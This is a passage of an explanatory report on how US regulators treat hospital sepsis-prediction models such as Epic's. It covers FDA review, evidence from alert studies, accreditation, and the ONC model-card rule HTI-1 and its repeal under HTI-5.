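Version 2 of Epic's model illustrates the main technical objection to review before use. Its alert thresholds varied widely among the four health systems that tested it. All four had retuned the model, so Wong and colleagues could not say how the untuned version would perform. An FDA test of the untuned version would have examined a model that none of the four used. Wong and colleagues also found that the model performed worse at the two systems whose data came only from large referral centers, where sepsis tends to begin later and patients are sicker.

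This variation shows that a test before release is not enough, but one could still reveal flaws that do not depend on the hospital, such as the label leakage in version 1. A reviewer who asked how accurate the model's predictions were before any sign of treatment could have found that problem before hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

The other main objection is cost. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that many EHR developers had deliberately limited their software to avoid "costly and uncertain regulation". He warned that useful tools might never reach doctors, or might arrive as separate products that fit poorly into their work. MedTech Dive reported that when he wrote the article, Gottlieb was a partner at a venture capital firm and on the board of the medical AI company Tempus AI.

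Gottlieb did not say how many features developers had abandoned, and the risk of regulation did not deter all of them, since Epic released two sepsis models without known FDA authorization. He also suggested that adding AI could turn an entire EHR into a device, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that treats each software function separately.

His concern about cost is more plausible for small companies and hospitals than for Epic. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA charged about $24,000 for a standard 510(k) application and about $162,000 for a De Novo request, with discounts for small businesses. Clinical studies can cost far more. The agency aimed to decide within 90 and 150 days, respectively, not counting the time applicants spent answering questions.

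Gottlieb wanted the FDA to set criteria for the design and validation of these tools, let developers release products that met the criteria, and then check how those products performed in everyday use. His proposal is much closer to the demand for testing after deployment than the usual division between supporters and opponents of regulation suggests.

### Benefits reported without FDA authorization

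Three studies of sepsis alerts reported benefits, and all three took place before the FDA authorized the first tool in this category. One was of the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which came from Johns Hopkins University and is marketed by Bayesian Health. Another was of COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that researchers at UCSD developed. In the third, MetroHealth in Cleveland tested an alert based on version 1 of Epic's model.

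| | TREWS | COMPOSER | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Five hospitals | Two emergency departments | One emergency department |
| Randomized | No | No | Yes |
| Patients analyzed | 6,877 | 6,217 | 598 |
| Comparison | Staff confirmed the alert within three hours, or did not | Deaths after launch, against a forecast | Staff saw the alert, or did not |
| Main result | Hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower | Hospital mortality 1.9 percentage points lower | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |

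TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients*. The analysis covered those with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reported a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points for the difference in mortality. Because TREWS had flagged every patient in the comparison, the result concerns how quickly staff responded and does not directly measure the effect of having the system.

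A slow response might also mean that the team was overstretched, which could harm patients in other ways. When Freethink asked Roy Adams, one of the researchers, about this possibility (*A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*), he said the team had tried to control for many such factors and that such conditions had little effect on how staff responded. Medical Xpress (2022) noted that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health.

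*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 145 days after it. Mortality among patients with sepsis fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 points. The larger figure of 1.9 points comes from a statistical model that predicted mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on that prediction. The study found a significant fall in mortality at only one of the two hospitals and did not measure whether alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics in patients without sepsis.

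The MetroHealth trial has the strongest design of the three, though it is by far the smallest. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned patients to standard care with or without an alert that doctors and emergency department pharmacists could see. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in the standard care group. Boussina and colleagues point out that other hospitals have not reproduced this result.

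The trial complicates both sides' arguments because it used version 1, which had done poorly in the Michigan test. A mediocre score may still speed up treatment if it reaches someone who can act on it, such as a pharmacist who can prepare the antibiotic. An FDA review based on accuracy alone could reject a useful alert or approve an accurate one that staff ignore.

Broader evidence also suggests that alerts help, but it doesn't establish which ones work. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower in hospitals that used an alert system. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about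 60% under standard care.

If these benefits are real, delaying such tools harms patients. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 22 more patients survived during COMPOSER's first five months of use, about as long as the FDA's target for a De Novo decision. But requiring authorization would not have prevented the study. Federal rules allow researchers to test unauthorized devices on patients, with FDA permission if the risk is significant and with only an ethics board's approval if it is not. The delay would mainly affect hospitals waiting for a finished product.

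### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, the law has partly addressed the problem of local tuning by allowing a developer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes how it intends to modify a device and how it will test each change. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* compares this to having one's tests approved before writing the software.

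For a sepsis model, such a plan could require the developer to test each hospital's retuned version on recent patients left out of the tuning. The alert would stay off unless the predictions it made before treatment began reached a set level of accuracy. This would put the duty on the developer, which can hire specialists once and use them at every site. Small hospitals would still have too few cases unless the plan allowed similar hospitals to pool their data.

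Monitoring after release is harder to design because a successful alert changes the treatment and outcomes that researchers would use to judge it. The FDA has asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, but that work is still preliminary, according to The Regulatory Review. The agency has yet to build a monitoring system that could replace review before release.

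### Accreditation instead of FDA review

Another approach is to check the hospital rather than approve the software. In *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*, Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022) proposed regulation at the level of the organization. In the United States, the Joint Commission is the obvious candidate for this role because it accredits most hospitals, and many rely on its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments.

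In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance advises hospitals to assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them after deployment and report safety problems confidentially. It covers both the tools hospitals buy and those they build, while FDA rules do not clearly cover both. The guidance is voluntary, but if the Joint Commission made local validation a condition of accreditation, a hospital that ignored the requirement could lose its accreditation.

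The coalition had earlier promoted a national network of assurance laboratories to test models for developers and hospitals. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large technology companies belonged to the coalition and could influence how their competitors' products were assessed. Laboratory testing also shares a weakness with a single FDA test, because a laboratory's patients may differ from those of the hospital that installs the model. Shared software could lower the cost of local checks, and Epic released an open-source validation tool in 2024. A hospital that uses the tool still has to decide what counts as sepsis and which scores to include, and different choices on these points produced very different results for Epic's own model.

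Hospitals and other providers have since argued that this work should fall mainly on developers. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper does not cover conventional models such as Epic's sepsis scores, but it raises the same question of who should test a tool that a hospital deploys. In it, the FDA proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

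Provider groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked that the rules reflect providers' experience of using these tools in complex clinical work and exclude software that does not legally qualify as a device.

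Providers have an interest in FDA review because it would shift cost and legal risk to developers. Still, their position weakens the case for relying on local validation alone. Developers know how a model works and can afford to test it repeatedly, but only the hospital has the patient records needed to check whether it works there. A workable rule would have to place requirements on both developers and hospitals.

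## What did the federal transparency rule require, and why is it being withdrawn?

Hospitals ran sepsis alerts without FDA review, but another federal agency required EHR suppliers to tell hospitals how they had built and tested their prediction tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted this requirement in December 2023 in a rule called HTI-1. It has applied to predictive tools since January 2025. In October 2026, ONC issued another rule, HTI-5, that removes the requirement effective December 28, 2026.

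### How ONC can regulate Epic

ONC runs a voluntary certification program for developers of health records software. Hospitals have a strong reason to buy certified products because, under Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program, a hospital that does not use certified software as required can lose three quarters of that year's increase in its inpatient payment rates. When HHS (2023) announced HTI-1, it said certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals. A company like Epic therefore cannot easily leave the program, and ONC can attach conditions to certification.

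Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) explains that HTI-1 covers predictive tools whether or not the FDA regulates them as devices. ONC described its powers as separate from the FDA's and worked with the FDA to avoid conflicting demands. ONC could therefore require disclosures about Epic's sepsis model without settling the dispute over urgent alerts.

HTI-1 applies to "predictive decision support interventions", which are tools that support decisions using relationships learned from training data. The definition applies regardless of a tool's risk or intended use, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023). Both versions of Epic's model qualify because Epic derived them from patient records. The definition excludes an alarm that sounds when a patient's temperature and heart rate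 pass limits chosen by experts, because those limits weren't learned from training data.

### The 31 source attributes

Developers do not have to offer predictive tools, but those that include them in certified software must disclose how they work, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. The rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on January 9, 2024, lists 31 facts about each tool. ONC calls them source attributes, and together they are often called a "model card". They fall into nine groups:

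| Group | Items | What the developer must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in decisions |
| Cautions | 2 | Unsuitable uses, known risks and limitations |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Which patients the data covered, how well they match the intended setting, and any use of demographic or social facts |
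| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, which data they used and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on original and outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often the developer checks the tool, and results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

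The software must show this information in plain language to a limited group of hospital users. It must also let selected users add or revise entries, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule does not require developers to publish the cards, so a patient or outside researcher may have no way to see one.

Developers must also analyze each predictive tool for problems with validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and take steps to reduce the risks they find. They must have policies for managing the data behind the tool, publish a summary of these practices and keep the information up to date.

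### What a model card could tell a hospital about a sepsis model

If HTI-1 had been in force when Epic released version 1 in 2018, hospitals could have learned from the card that the training data came from three health systems and ended in 2015. Epic would also have had to explain how those data related to the hospitals that would use the model.

The card would also have shown who, if anyone, had tested the model on outside patients. HTI-1 does not require developers to run such a test, but the software must indicate when no information on external validation is available. A purchasing committee could therefore have seen, three years before the Michigan study, that Epic had no independent test to report.

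But the card would not have shown the lower accuracy that the Michigan team later found, because Epic would probably have entered its own figures. HTI-1 requires performance results but doesn't specify which measures to use, or which scores to count when a patient's score changes during a stay.

The disclosures could also have left out the definition of sepsis, which mattered for Epic's model. None of the rule's 31 items specifically requires a definition of the outcome that the model predicts. The closest item is a description of the tool's output, and "a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100" might have satisfied it. A hospital would then not know whether "sepsis" meant a billing code or a clinical definition.

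The other fact is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, which contributed to label leakage. The rule's item on inputs covers race, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and the like, but not clinicians' orders. Epic might have had to mention the leakage as a known limitation, but only if it had recognized the problem.

HTI-1 also sets no minimum accuracy, and ONC does not approve individual models. A developer can meet the disclosure requirement with a poor model if the model card describes it accurately. Hospitals have to judge for themselves whether a tool is valid and safe.

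### Tools from other suppliers

The duty to supply source attributes covers only tools that a developer provides as part of its certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). If a hospital builds its own sepsis model or buys one directly from a specialist company, its EHR supplier does not have to find out how the model works. The EHR only has to give the hospital a place to record that information.

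ONC proposed that certified software indicate when source attributes for other parties' tools were unavailable, but left this out of the final rule, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. As a result, a hospital might see all the source attributes for Epic's model and none for a competing product that does the same job. The rule still covers EHR suppliers, the most common source of these tools.

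### The proposal to remove the cards

ONC released the HTI-5 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HHS, 2025), on December 22, 2025, and took comments until February 27, 2026. The proposal would remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revise seven. One revision would remove the source attributes and the risk-management duty from the decision support criterion.

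Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opposed this change in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). He identified four reasons that ONC had given for it:

1. Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards.
2. The savings and other benefits that ONC expected in 2023 have not appeared.
3. Certified developers face requirements that other companies selling similar AI tools do not.
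4. Removing the requirements will reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation.

ONC also cited executive orders. Bonta cited federal court decisions in reply, arguing that a president's order does not excuse an agency from justifying its rules. His letter focused on discrimination and mentioned the 2021 Michigan study only in a footnote. Its main example was an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study in *Science* found that the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it used health care costs as a proxy for illness, and less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

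### Did anyone use the cards?

ONC said there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had "accessed, recorded, or modified a single source attribute". It also said no published research showed that the disclosures had helped health care organizations evaluate or use AI.

Bonta relied on his office's inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools, not on a study of that kind. Many hospitals told the office that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built the tools, and said vendors often treated important information as proprietary. The inquiry began in August 2022, more than two years before the disclosure requirement took effect. It shows that hospitals needed the information, but not that they used the cards once they had them.

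He also cited the Coalition for Health AI, the industry and health system group that later published guidance with the Joint Commission. The coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. It also surveyed its members, and about 90% of the more than 150 responses rated transparency about AI as important. The respondents belonged to a group that promotes model cards, and the survey measured their opinions rather than their use of the federal cards.

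The lack of evidence is a weak argument for ONC, too, because the requirement was less than a year old when the agency made its claim, and hospitals have little reason to publish how often staff open a screen. ONC could have surveyed hospitals before proposing to remove the requirement. Neither ONC in its claim nor Bonta in his reply established how complete the cards were, which would also affect how useful people found them.

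Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the cards mattered most to the teams responsible for AI governance, purchasing and safety, rather than to bedside clinicians. Such a team might read a card once before a hospital switches on a tool, then return to it if the tool performs worse than the vendor promised. Rare use during patient care would therefore be a poor measure of the card's value.

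The commenters' argument is a good answer to ONC's point about busy clinicians, and it fits how hospitals choose software. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a governance guide, describes the rule as the federal regulation that AI governance programs at academic medical centers encounter most often in clinical work. But ONC's statement about the lack of evidence also covered administrators, and the argument does not show that the cards changed any committee's decisions.

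### The final rule

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. Pennic lists three AI requirements that the rule ends: the source attributes, the risk-management duty and the duty to keep both up to date.

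The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect on December 28, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, 2027, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic gives December 28 as the date the AI changes take effect.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that removing unnecessary requirements will give developers more time for providers' needs. ONC also expects that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give providers more choice. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also said the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

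HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year continuing indefinitely from 2027, discounted at 7%. The figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much developers will save by dropping the model cards. Hospitals that still want the information may have to spend more time obtaining it.

ONC's concern about unequal treatment has some merit, because Epic must disclose facts about its sepsis model that a company selling a rival model directly to hospitals can keep private. Bonta argued that ONC should not lower its standard to match the least regulated companies. But ONC could not extend the requirement to all developers, because its rules apply only to those in its certification program.

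The argument that safety is the FDA's responsibility is harder to accept for these tools. There is no public sign that the FDA has reviewed Epic's sepsis alerts, and it has no authority over decision support that falls outside the device definition. HTI-1 covered both unreviewed tools and those outside the definition. Removing it leaves a gap unless the FDA enforces its interpretation or Congress gives some agency a broader role.

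ONC was more receptive to objections about privacy and security. It had proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*. Small and rural providers had worried that they lacked the bargaining power to secure those features by contract, a problem that also applies to model cards. Gayed, who supports the rule, thinks it makes sense to treat security and model cards differently because buyers cannot easily verify security, while the market can decide how vendors explain their AI. However, hospitals cannot easily verify where a model's training data came from either.

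The EHR Association (2026), which represents software developers, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement did not mention the model cards.

### What remains after December 28

Hospitals will still be subject to Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal funds. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools will lead to discrimination. This duty would cover a sepsis model that uses a patient's age.

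Section 1557 concerns discrimination rather than accuracy, so it does not replace HTI-1. A model that missed two thirds of sepsis cases in every group of patients might not violate Section 1557. The duty to comply falls on hospitals, which often need the developer's help to find out what inputs a model uses. Bonta warned that removing the cards would make compliance much harder.

Developers can still provide model cards voluntarily, and some have a legal incentive to disclose at least part of the same information. A tool that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations may fall outside the definition of a medical device, though the FDA believes urgent sepsis alerts are devices even if they allow this review.

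Hospitals can also demand the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and require the vendor to update them whenever the model changes. For a sepsis model, a hospital would benefit from adding the outcome definition, the full list of inputs and the model's accuracy measured before any sign of treatment, none of which HTI-1 specifically required. A large health system may be able to get these terms from Epic, but a small hospital that already depends on Epic's software will have much less leverage.
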